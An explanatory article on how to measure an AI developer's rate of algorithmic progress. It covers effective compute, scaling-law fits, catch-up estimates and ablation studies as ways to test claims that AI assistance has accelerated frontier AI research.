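# Measuring an AI Developer's Rate of Algorithmic Progress to Check Claims That AI Speeds Up Its Research

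## What counts as algorithmic progress, and why claims of acceleration need a check

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods or data behind an AI model that lets its developer reach a given capability with less training compute, the computation used to produce the model. A developer can also get a better model by using more compute with the same methods, and the large developers do both. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving the methods. AI models now do a good part of it, and developers say this has made their research much faster.

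Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself*, for instance, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic itself thinks both figures overstate the real gain. Both also measure activity. A company can merge a lot of code without learning how to train a better model, so anyone who wants to know whether the research has sped up has to look at what it produces.

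### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets a little better at predicting each next piece of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor, which is equivalent because a good predictor can store a text in less space by recording only what it failed to predict. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other techniques in the field merely harness the intelligence that this simple process creates.

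Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in these runs. Developers also need computing power to serve models to customers, and experiment compute for the many smaller runs in which researchers try out ideas.

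Those ideas include changes to the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting its numbers) and the schedule of the training run. They also include changes to the data, such as scraping more of the web, removing junk and giving some kinds of text more weight. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested which kind of change has mattered more. They trained small models on many combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tested, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7.

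The word "algorithmic" is a bit misleading because better data counts too, as the research group Epoch AI also points out. Patel and Han are cautious about generalizing their result because they suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models, which have spare capacity. Much of the work on model design also made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory. A measure of compute saved at small scale misses almost all of that contribution.

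### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Suppose a new recipe needs a third of the compute that the old one needed for the same result. Its compute multiplier is 3. If the developer also doubles the number of chips in the training run, the new model is as good as one that the old recipe would have produced with six times the original compute. That product is effective compute:

effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

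The multipliers from separate innovations can be multiplied together if the innovations do not interfere with each other. Patel and Han found that their data and model gains were mostly independent, which would make the combined multiplier at their scale roughly 44 over six years. Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale is the sum of the growth from better recipes and the growth from bigger training runs.

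The definition relies on a comparison that no developer runs at full scale, because it would mean spending a frontier budget on an outdated recipe. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey by the evaluation group METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the earlier date's algorithms, if it had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Without time for adaptation, the old recipe might fail for trivial reasons, which would make the multiplier too high.

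An innovation's multiplier can vary for two reasons. One is that it depends on what counts as "the same result". Researchers have often used pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Patel and Han could not, because they were changing the text the models learned from, so they used benchmarks, which are noisier. METR rejected pretraining loss for its survey because it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. The survey instead defined the comparison by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the relative economic value of two models, which is closer to what people care about but much harder to compute.

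Measured algorithmic progress can also depend on scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute, though its design hadn't changed. If many innovations behave like this, a developer that only scales up its training will record algorithmic progress without any new discovery. The evidence comes from small runs, though, so applying it at frontier scale requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

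### From AI assistance to a better model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can help at every stage. But for that help to produce a better model, researchers must get more done, complete more or better experiments, and find some ideas good enough to add to the training recipe, and those ideas must save compute at full scale. Each kind of evidence concerns some part of this chain.

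| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI assistance | Agents run; share of research work that AI performs |
| Researcher output | Staff surveys; code merged |
| Experiments completed | Experiments per researcher per week; time from idea to result |
| Ideas adopted | Changes that enter the recipe for the next large model |
| Compute multipliers | Compute that old and new recipes need for the same result |
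| Model capability | Pretraining loss; combined benchmark scores |

Most of what developers publish falls in the top rows. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) offers three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. All three are useful, but none measures results.

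A large gain near the top of the table can lead to a much smaller one further down, most simply because AI speeds up some work more than other work. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same week's work takes a little over half a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. In practice, people shift their time towards the work AI has sped up, which increases the overall gain. Kwa (2026), in a METR note whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, allows for this shift and estimates that an eightfold rise in code gives a researcher uplift of roughly 2.8, meaning that researchers without AI would have to work about 2.8 times as fast to match what they produce with it.

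Even that figure assumes that the new code is worth as much as the old. Kwa doubts this because AI may write longer code for the same function, and people now build small tools that they would not have written by hand. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about value. A team that would need four weeks to redo last week's work by hand has not necessarily become four times as productive, because without AI it would have picked different work. Answers to such questions are unreliable in any case. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, their framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

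Chips are a further limit. Researchers who think and type faster still have to wait for their experiments to run. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt works through the consequences with a simple formula, in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If uplift is 4 and experiment compute stays constant, algorithmic progress goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt guesses that algorithmic progress supplies about two thirds of overall AI progress and that larger training runs, which AI assistance does not affect, supply the rest. The overall speed-up is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents used in this estimate. An exponent of 0.7 on labour gives an overall speed-up of about 2.1, and 0.3 gives about 1.3. Greenblatt also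 did not believe that uplift was 4. The post gives a guess of about 1.55 for spring 2026, which by the same calculation would speed up overall progress by less than a fifth.

One can also work backwards from the overall rate of progress to the labour speed-up it implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If training compute grows at its old rate, compute multipliers have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the labour speed-up has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in multipliers. After some allowance for uncertainty, that comes to between 4 and 9, and Cotra's figure for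 late 2026, after months of faster progress, is nearer 10. Greenblatt's formula gives a little over 5 for the same doubling. Anthropic had earlier said that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40 if the fourfold survey figure is taken at face value. Greenblatt found this hard to believe and suspected that the survey mostly reflected respondents' mood. People who agree that overall progress has doubled can therefore disagree several-fold about the labour speed-up that implies.

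The quality of the ideas also matters. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing what to pursue. A laboratory in that position can test many more ideas that it would once have skipped. The number of experiments it runs then rises steeply, but its compute multipliers may barely increase.

Measures lower in the table are less affected by this problem because they are taken after any shrinkage has happened. Their weakness is that many things besides AI can change them. A developer can raise its benchmark scores with a bigger training run, better data from an outside supplier, or closer attention to the benchmarks themselves. It can also hire more people or buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers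 have become faster has good reason to buy more chips, since researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. AI help and experiment compute then increase together, and the capability curve alone cannot separate their effects.

### The acceleration factor

An acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. For example, "twice as fast" is a factor of two, but it has no definite meaning without the earlier period and the scale used to measure progress.

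An acceleration factor depends on the baseline period, so a complete claim has to specify one. If a developer's effective compute doubles twice in 2023, three times in 2024 and six times in 2025, its acceleration factor for 2025 can correctly be given as 3 against 2023, 2 against 2024, or 2.4 against the average of both years. METR's pilot survey, an example of a complete statement, defined a threefold acceleration as any two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

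The choice of scale can be even more misleading. If effective compute is 1, 4, 16 and 64 in successive years, progress is steady at two doublings a year. But the yearly increases are 3, 12 and 48, so on a linear scale each year seems to bring four times as much progress as the year before. Analysts therefore usually work with doublings or logarithms.

Logarithms do not make different measures interchangeable, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not show that OpenAI has sped up more than Anthropic, whose pace doubled. The Anthropic figure comes from a combined benchmark score with a different baseline, and a given drop in loss may not correspond to the same amount of progress as a given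 rise in that score.

A faster rate is also easy to confuse with a one-time jump in level. Here are three imaginary developers, with progress in total doublings of effective compute:

| End of year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| One-time jump in year 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Faster rate from year 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

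At the end of year 3, the lower two rows are identical. Both developers made four doublings that year instead of two, so an analyst would give both an acceleration factor of 2. A year later, the factor is back to 1 for the developer that jumped and still 2 for the other. An unusually large training run or the adoption of a rival's good idea can produce such a jump. The developer keeps the gain, but the gain is no reason to expect faster progress the next year.

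AI assistance may itself produce something in between. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further compute multiplier takes more work to find. Cotra points out that growth in staff and compute used to offset this, keeping progress at its old pace. Without faster growth in compute, a developer can hold a new, faster pace only if its research labour also grows faster. Hiring cannot supply that growth, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising. If an AI tool made every researcher five times as fast and then never improved, progress would speed up at first and then gradually slow towards its old rate. The developer would stay permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but its lead would stop growing.

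## Estimating efficiency gains from public data on many models

Outsiders cannot rerun a developer's old and new recipes to see how much compute each one needs, but they can look at the models that developers have already trained. Analysts use much the same method in every study. They collect models whose training compute, release date and performance are known, fit an equation in which performance depends on compute and date, and use it to calculate how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. They need an equation because two models rarely perform exactly alike, and the result depends heavily on which equation they choose.

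### Threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

For a long time the standard figure came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss on Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a known formula for how loss falls as a model grows:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

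L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

The formula has no term for better methods, so the researchers replaced N and D with effective versions that grow exponentially with the publication date, at rates n and d. A model from a later year then behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it was. Effective compute grows at the rate n + d, so it doubles every ln 2/(n + d) years.

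The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for a given loss fell about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The interval is probably too narrow because it doesn't account for uncertainty about the form of the equation. The researchers tried about 90 variants, and pooling the ten best barely changed the median but widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval on updated data and got 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

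The estimate is out of date because it covers progress only up to 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else done after pretraining, and relies on texts that nobody now uses to judge a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites it as an efficiency gain of 2 to 6 times a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still includes it in a pool of four estimates.

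The equation assumes a constant rate of progress. To look for a change in that rate, Ho and colleagues (2024) split the data at a series of years from 2016 to 2020 and compared the doubling times before and after each split. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but the other splits showed only marginal differences. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and that their method lacked the statistical power to rule out a weaker one, even with more than a decade of data from the whole field.

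Whitfill (2025) points out a more basic problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation treats all developers as having the same algorithms in a given year. In reality, some have better algorithms, and developers decide how big a model to train after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, an analyst will attribute some of the gains from algorithms to data, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. But a developer with much better algorithms might use less data, since it can lead the market without using more. In that case, the analyst would overestimate algorithmic progress.

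Whitfill gives one indication of the size of the problem. The exponent β, which governs how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the estimate could be nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole rate, a 2.7-fold yearly gain would shrink to about 12%. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, and the 2024 paper attributes the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its data. Still, the same objection applies to nearly every estimate that relies on models developers chose to build, including later estimates.

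### Sixfold or ninefold: separating the recipe from the compute

Extending the series past 2023 required a new yardstick, because models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models, the same approach that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

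C = k · log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is how much capability increases with compute when the recipe stays the same. The remainder, b, represents the quality of the recipe, so a model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability.

Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so a single fit cannot easily separate the effects of size and design. The researchers therefore estimated k only within families of models that a developer had trained with one recipe at several sizes. Only three families qualified, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the average was 0.168.

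Given k, one can calculate b for any model whose compute is known. Suppose a new model scores 0.5 points higher than its predecessor and used ten times the compute. The extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points, and the other 0.11 is a gain in b. To gain that 0.11 from compute alone, the developer would have had to multiply compute by a further e^(0.11/0.168) ≈ 1.9, so the new recipe's compute multiplier is about 2.

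Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate excludes models known to be distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs.

However, the most capable model at a given date may not have the best recipe, because a developer can take the lead with a mediocre recipe and a very large training run. Ho and colleagues (2025) therefore also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, regardless of capability, and found that the compute required fell about ninefold a year, with estimates ranging from 3-fold to 40-fold.

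Both results depend heavily on those twelve Llama models. This is what each family's slope implies:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Most capable models | Models with the best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× a year | 8× a year |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× a year | 4× a year |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× a year | 30× a year |

The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to drop it. When the confidence intervals for each model family are included, the sixfold estimate could be anywhere from 1x to 50x.

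Other ways of analyzing the same data give similarly scattered estimates. Estimating k from all models together, ignoring their dates, attributes to compute some improvements that only arrived at the same time. The slope rises to 0.22 and the yearly gain for the most capable models falls to 2.7-fold. An ordinary regression on compute and date together gives a gain of 20-fold. Neither method is good, as the researchers explain, but it is worrying that the results of two conventional shortcuts differ by a factor of seven.

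The equation also assumes that a better recipe improves the efficiency of small and large models by the same factor, which was not true of the Transformer. The available data are too sparse to correct for this.

### Sixteenfold to sixtyfold: catching up

A third approach does not use k. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, examines how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it.

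Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. Scher then fixed a score, say 30, and found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the rate for that score. Scher repeated this at intervals of five points, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average of the logarithmic slopes, weighted by how trustworthy Scher judged each one, gave 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

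The individual lines give very different rates. The rate was about twofold a year at a score of 50, based on just two models, and almost 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold a year.

One critic argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the next competent model to reach the same score would look like a breakthrough, even though it might be no better than what other developers could already have built. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded that the objection, as stated, was wrong.

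The general worry seems right to me­thodologists on both sides, however, and there is a spectacular example of it.

Scher lists sensitivity to outliers as a major limitation. Ho and colleagues (2025) tried nearly the same method as a check on their own and considered it unreliable. It gave them rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They also noted that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that fivefold gain in a month would be a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

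There are other reasons to think the catch-up figure is too high. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and more of the test questions may have leaked into their training text. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also move some of the compute from training to use. In Scher's sanity check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, but it writes so much more text per answer that it costs more to run.

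### Why the numbers differ

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | All models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | About 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI | The cheapest models to repeat an earlier result | 16–60× | 2–200× |

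The last range, centred on 20, is Scher's overall judgement of catch-up progress in the recent past and the following year. The other ranges come from the statistical fits.

The figures in the table measure different things, so they don't show that progress has sped up from threefold to sixtyfold. The 2024 figure is an average over the whole field for one skill, predicting text. The sixfold figure covers the models that set capability records, some of which did so by using more compute rather than better algorithms. The catch-up figure starts from a record and includes everything that makes the record easier to repeat, such as knowing that it is possible, copying published methods and training on the first model's outputs. It is the most relevant figure for a government worried about how soon a dangerous capability will spread to smaller developers. The ninefold figure comes closest to measuring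 the pace of research at a leading developer because it follows the best recipes, but it describes the best of the whole field rather than any one developer.

Epoch AI's 2026 review of this literature gives a best guess that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and warns that this guess might change from day to day. That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

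### What goes wrong with a single developer

To check a claim of acceleration, one would want to run the same calculation on one company's models from before and after its researchers began to rely on AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest so far. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and splits each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: the effect of compute, a gain shared by all developers in the same period, an advantage specific to the developer, and a remainder specific to the model.

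The shared gain was 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Efficiency varied even more between developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently.

These are levels of efficiency, but calculating an acceleration factor requires rates. The analysis gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period because Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let it change over time. Any improvement in a company's own methods therefore ends up in the part the analysis leaves unexplained, along with luck and specialization. Even the shared gain is too noisy to show a change of pace. The estimated coefficients show all of that gain between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which is implausible because it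 would mean the whole field stopped improving in 2024.

The study has the least data on the companies whose claims most need checking. The researchers normally included only companies with more than three models, but they made exceptions for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because these were too important to leave out. Anthropic's coefficient implies that it was about nine times as efficient as a small developer, but the estimate is of little use because a rough 95% interval runs from one-fifth to nearly 400 times as efficient.

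Data from more releases would improve the estimate only to a limited extent. Within the major developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency made 41 times better use of their compute than models at the 10th, after allowing for release period. That gap is several times larger than a typical estimate of a year's progress, so the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which two models one compares. Alibaba's Qwen models are a good example, because the company publishes enough to estimate their compute. One set of Qwen comparisons at equal compute, in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, gives gains of roughly 1 to 10 times a year, while the pair that Scher chose implies about 40 times a year.

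Most frontier developers do not disclose their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to use a public website's guesses for the large proprietary models. Such guesses can be badly wrong. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

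If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by a factor of three, the error cancels when they compare one model with the next. But if they are right about last year's model and overestimate this year's compute by a factor of four, they will report a 12-fold efficiency gain as a threefold one. Outsiders tend to assume that compute keeps growing on trend, so if a company improves its models without larger training runs, they will underestimate its algorithmic progress.

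Uncertainty about k affects the estimated acceleration less than it affects the yearly rates. Suppose a developer's capability score rises by 0.55 points one year and 1.1 the next, while its compute grows fivefold each year. Its algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of about 2.5 using the LLaMA 3.1 slope, or about 3.4 using the LLaMA 2 slope. This range is tolerable, given that the same two slopes imply yearly gains of 20-fold and 4-fold in the published estimates. The compute figures matter as much. With the average slope, the acceleration factor is about 3 if compute kept growing fivefold, and nearly 4 if it stopped growing in the second year.

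### Borrowed ideas and distillation

With a developer's true compute figures and plenty of models, an outsider could estimate how quickly the developer's recipe improved. That is different from how quickly its own researchers improved it, because developers also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and copy what they can infer from each other's products.

The arrival of reasoning models may be a case of this. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist added a note to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts, comparing the benchmark trends of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance, but nostalgebraist asks why it could not have come from the same innovation, large-scale reinforcement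 learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not good enough in 2024.

The timing alone does not settle the matter, and efficiency estimates cannot settle it either, because an idea raises b by the same amount wherever it came from. Subtracting the gain shared by the whole field would understate the developer's own contribution, since the shared gain includes ideas that the developer invented and others copied. A developer whose discoveries leaked quickly would seem to contribute very little.

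Distillation creates a similar problem with compute. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs can use little compute to gain much of the larger model's ability. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT, distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability for about 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute makes this look like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but DistilBERT could not exist without the compute used to train BERT.

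Scher thinks it unprincipled to exclude distilled models, because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. This is a good argument when measuring catch-up, because someone who wants to repeat a result cheaply can use a teacher model that someone else paid to train. It is much weaker when measuring how fast a company's research is progressing. A company that trains one very large model and then sells smaller models distilled from it will appear to have become much more efficient, even if its methods have not changed.

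Outsiders often cannot tell when this has happened. Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the distilled models they knew of, but developers rarely disclose the practice, and they suspected that even OpenAI's o3, then a frontier model, might have learned partly from GPT-4.5. The same is true of synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. If the company never released the teacher model, its compute appears in no public dataset, and outsiders cannot see why the student appears so efficient.

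## Measuring efficiency gains with a developer's own training runs

Unlike outsiders, a developer can train models with its old and new recipes, using known amounts of compute, and compare them on the same test text. It still has to make several choices, some of which greatly change the measured efficiency gain.

### From two loss curves to a multiplier

Researchers usually measure performance by pretraining loss on text that they keep out of training. The developer trains the old recipe at several sizes, each with perhaps three times the compute of the one before, and does the same with the new recipe. It then fits a scaling law to each set of results, an equation that relates loss L to training compute C:

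L = E + A/C^a

The loss is E + A/C^a, where E is the irreducible error and C is the amount of compute. The reducible part, A/C^a, forms a straight line when plotted against C with both axes logarithmic. The developer picks a value of C, reads off the new recipe's loss, and works out how much compute the old recipe would need to match it. If the old recipe would need m times C, the new recipe's compute multiplier is m.

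Suppose that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05) under both recipes, and that at equal compute the new recipe's reducible loss is 3% lower. The old recipe has to make up that 3% with compute alone:

m^(−0.05) = 0.97, so m = 0.97^(−20) ≈ 1.84

Extra compute reduces loss so slowly that a 3% cut is equivalent to 84% more compute. For the same reason, small errors in the loss become large errors in the multiplier. If the measured reducible loss is off by half a percent, m is off by about 10% (1.005^20 ≈ 1.105). If the total loss is 2.4, of which 0.5 is reducible, that half a percent is only 0.0025, so the developer has to know the total loss to about one part in a thousand.

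The compute multiplier also depends on the scaling exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted an exponent of 0.093 to small modern Transformers, and they cite an earlier study that found 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting up the text. The same 3% cut in loss would give a multiplier of about 1.39 with the first exponent and 1.22 with the second. A developer can therefore convert a drop in loss into compute only after fitting the scaling law for that recipe and test text.

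Four training runs at a thousandth, a three-hundredth, a hundredth and a thirtieth of a flagship model's compute together use less than 5% of the flagship's compute. But the developer then has to extrapolate from them, and the further it extrapolates, the more an error in the fitted exponent distorts the efficiency multiplier. If the new recipe's fitted exponent is 0.051 and the true value is 0.050, the multiplier will be about 7% too high after a thirtyfold extrapolation and about 26% too high after a 100,000-fold one.

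Deciding how much to tune the old recipe is harder. Gundlach and colleagues, who work mostly at MIT, faced this problem with the LSTM, an older design. They first trained a small LSTM with the settings that a leading 2017 paper recommended for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it memorizing its data. Its loss was 6.5. When they turned dropout off, the loss fell to 5.9. According to their fitted scaling law, that change lowered the loss as much as using about eight times the compute would have, which is roughly the whole advantage they later measured for a modern Transformer at small scale.

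Dropout made sense in 2017, when developers trained on datasets small enough for a model to memorize, but it no longer does with today's enormous datasets. A developer that reruns an old recipe unchanged may therefore record a large gain that a competent engineer could have gotten just by adjusting the old recipe. The risk of overstating progress this way is greater if AI agents now tune each new recipe exhaustively and nobody retunes the old one.

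### Removing innovations one at a time

Comparing whole recipes gives the total efficiency gain but does not show which changes produced it. To find out, researchers use ablation. They put one old component back into the finished recipe, retrain, and measure how much more compute the altered model needs to reach the same performance.

Gundlach and colleagues altered a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained each altered version at several learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and compared versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

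| Newer choice | Compute multiplier over the older choice |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the network's signals before each attention step rather than after | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer rather than the older SGD | 1.87 |
| A newer way of encoding the order of words | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the rule that shapes a unit's output | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

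Papers proposing an innovation usually reported a much bigger gain from it than the researchers found in their own tests, or than later papers reported when they merely included it in a comparison. A company that adds up the gains its teams report for their own ideas may well overestimate its progress in the same way.

Multiplying the separate gains without checking would also be wrong. The gains in the table, excluding the optimizer's, multiply to about 3.4, but when Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with all of those older components at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare measuring the gains separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the Model T because nothing around it fits, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

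Suppose two innovations are useless separately but together make training three times as efficient. Removing either one loses the entire gain, so each gets a multiplier of 3, and their product of 9 overstates the gain. The product can also understate it. If two innovations fix the same problem and either one alone doubles efficiency, removing one has no effect because the other still works. Each then gets a multiplier of 1, although removing both would halve efficiency.

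The size of the discrepancy in this experiment is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from the fitted scaling laws, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training curves instead, the combined gain was 2.7, not far below the product. Patel and Han found little interaction between data and model design. A developer can avoid the question by comparing whole recipes to measure its rate of progress and using ablation only to work out where the gain came from.

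### When the multiplier grows with compute

The worked example assumed that both recipes have the same exponent, which makes m the same at every scale. If the old recipe's reducible loss is A/C^a and the new one's is B/C^b, then

m = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

When b is larger than a, the new recipe's curve is steeper and its advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues call this kind of innovation scale-dependent.

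They tested for it by training LSTMs and Transformers over a range of sizes, choosing learning rates separately for each design. In these experiments, mentioned earlier, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold. In a later revision, the exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by roughly 2.4. The Retro Transformer's exponent, 0.089, was close to the modern Transformer's, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer components as giving a constant gain, but even the small difference in exponents would roughly double the gain between 10^15 and 10^23 operations.

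The second scale-dependent innovation was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers put most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers, using a model called Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit without new training runs. By their formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule saves little compute at 10^20 operations but nearly 90% at 2 × 10^23.

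Extrapolated to the frontier, these two changes account for 91% of the efficiency gained by 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale. The revision lowers the estimated total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. The 2024 study of published models had implied about 22,000-fold for the same years. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from a couple of old ones, whose benefits grew as developers increased the compute in their largest training runs about 4.2-fold a year.

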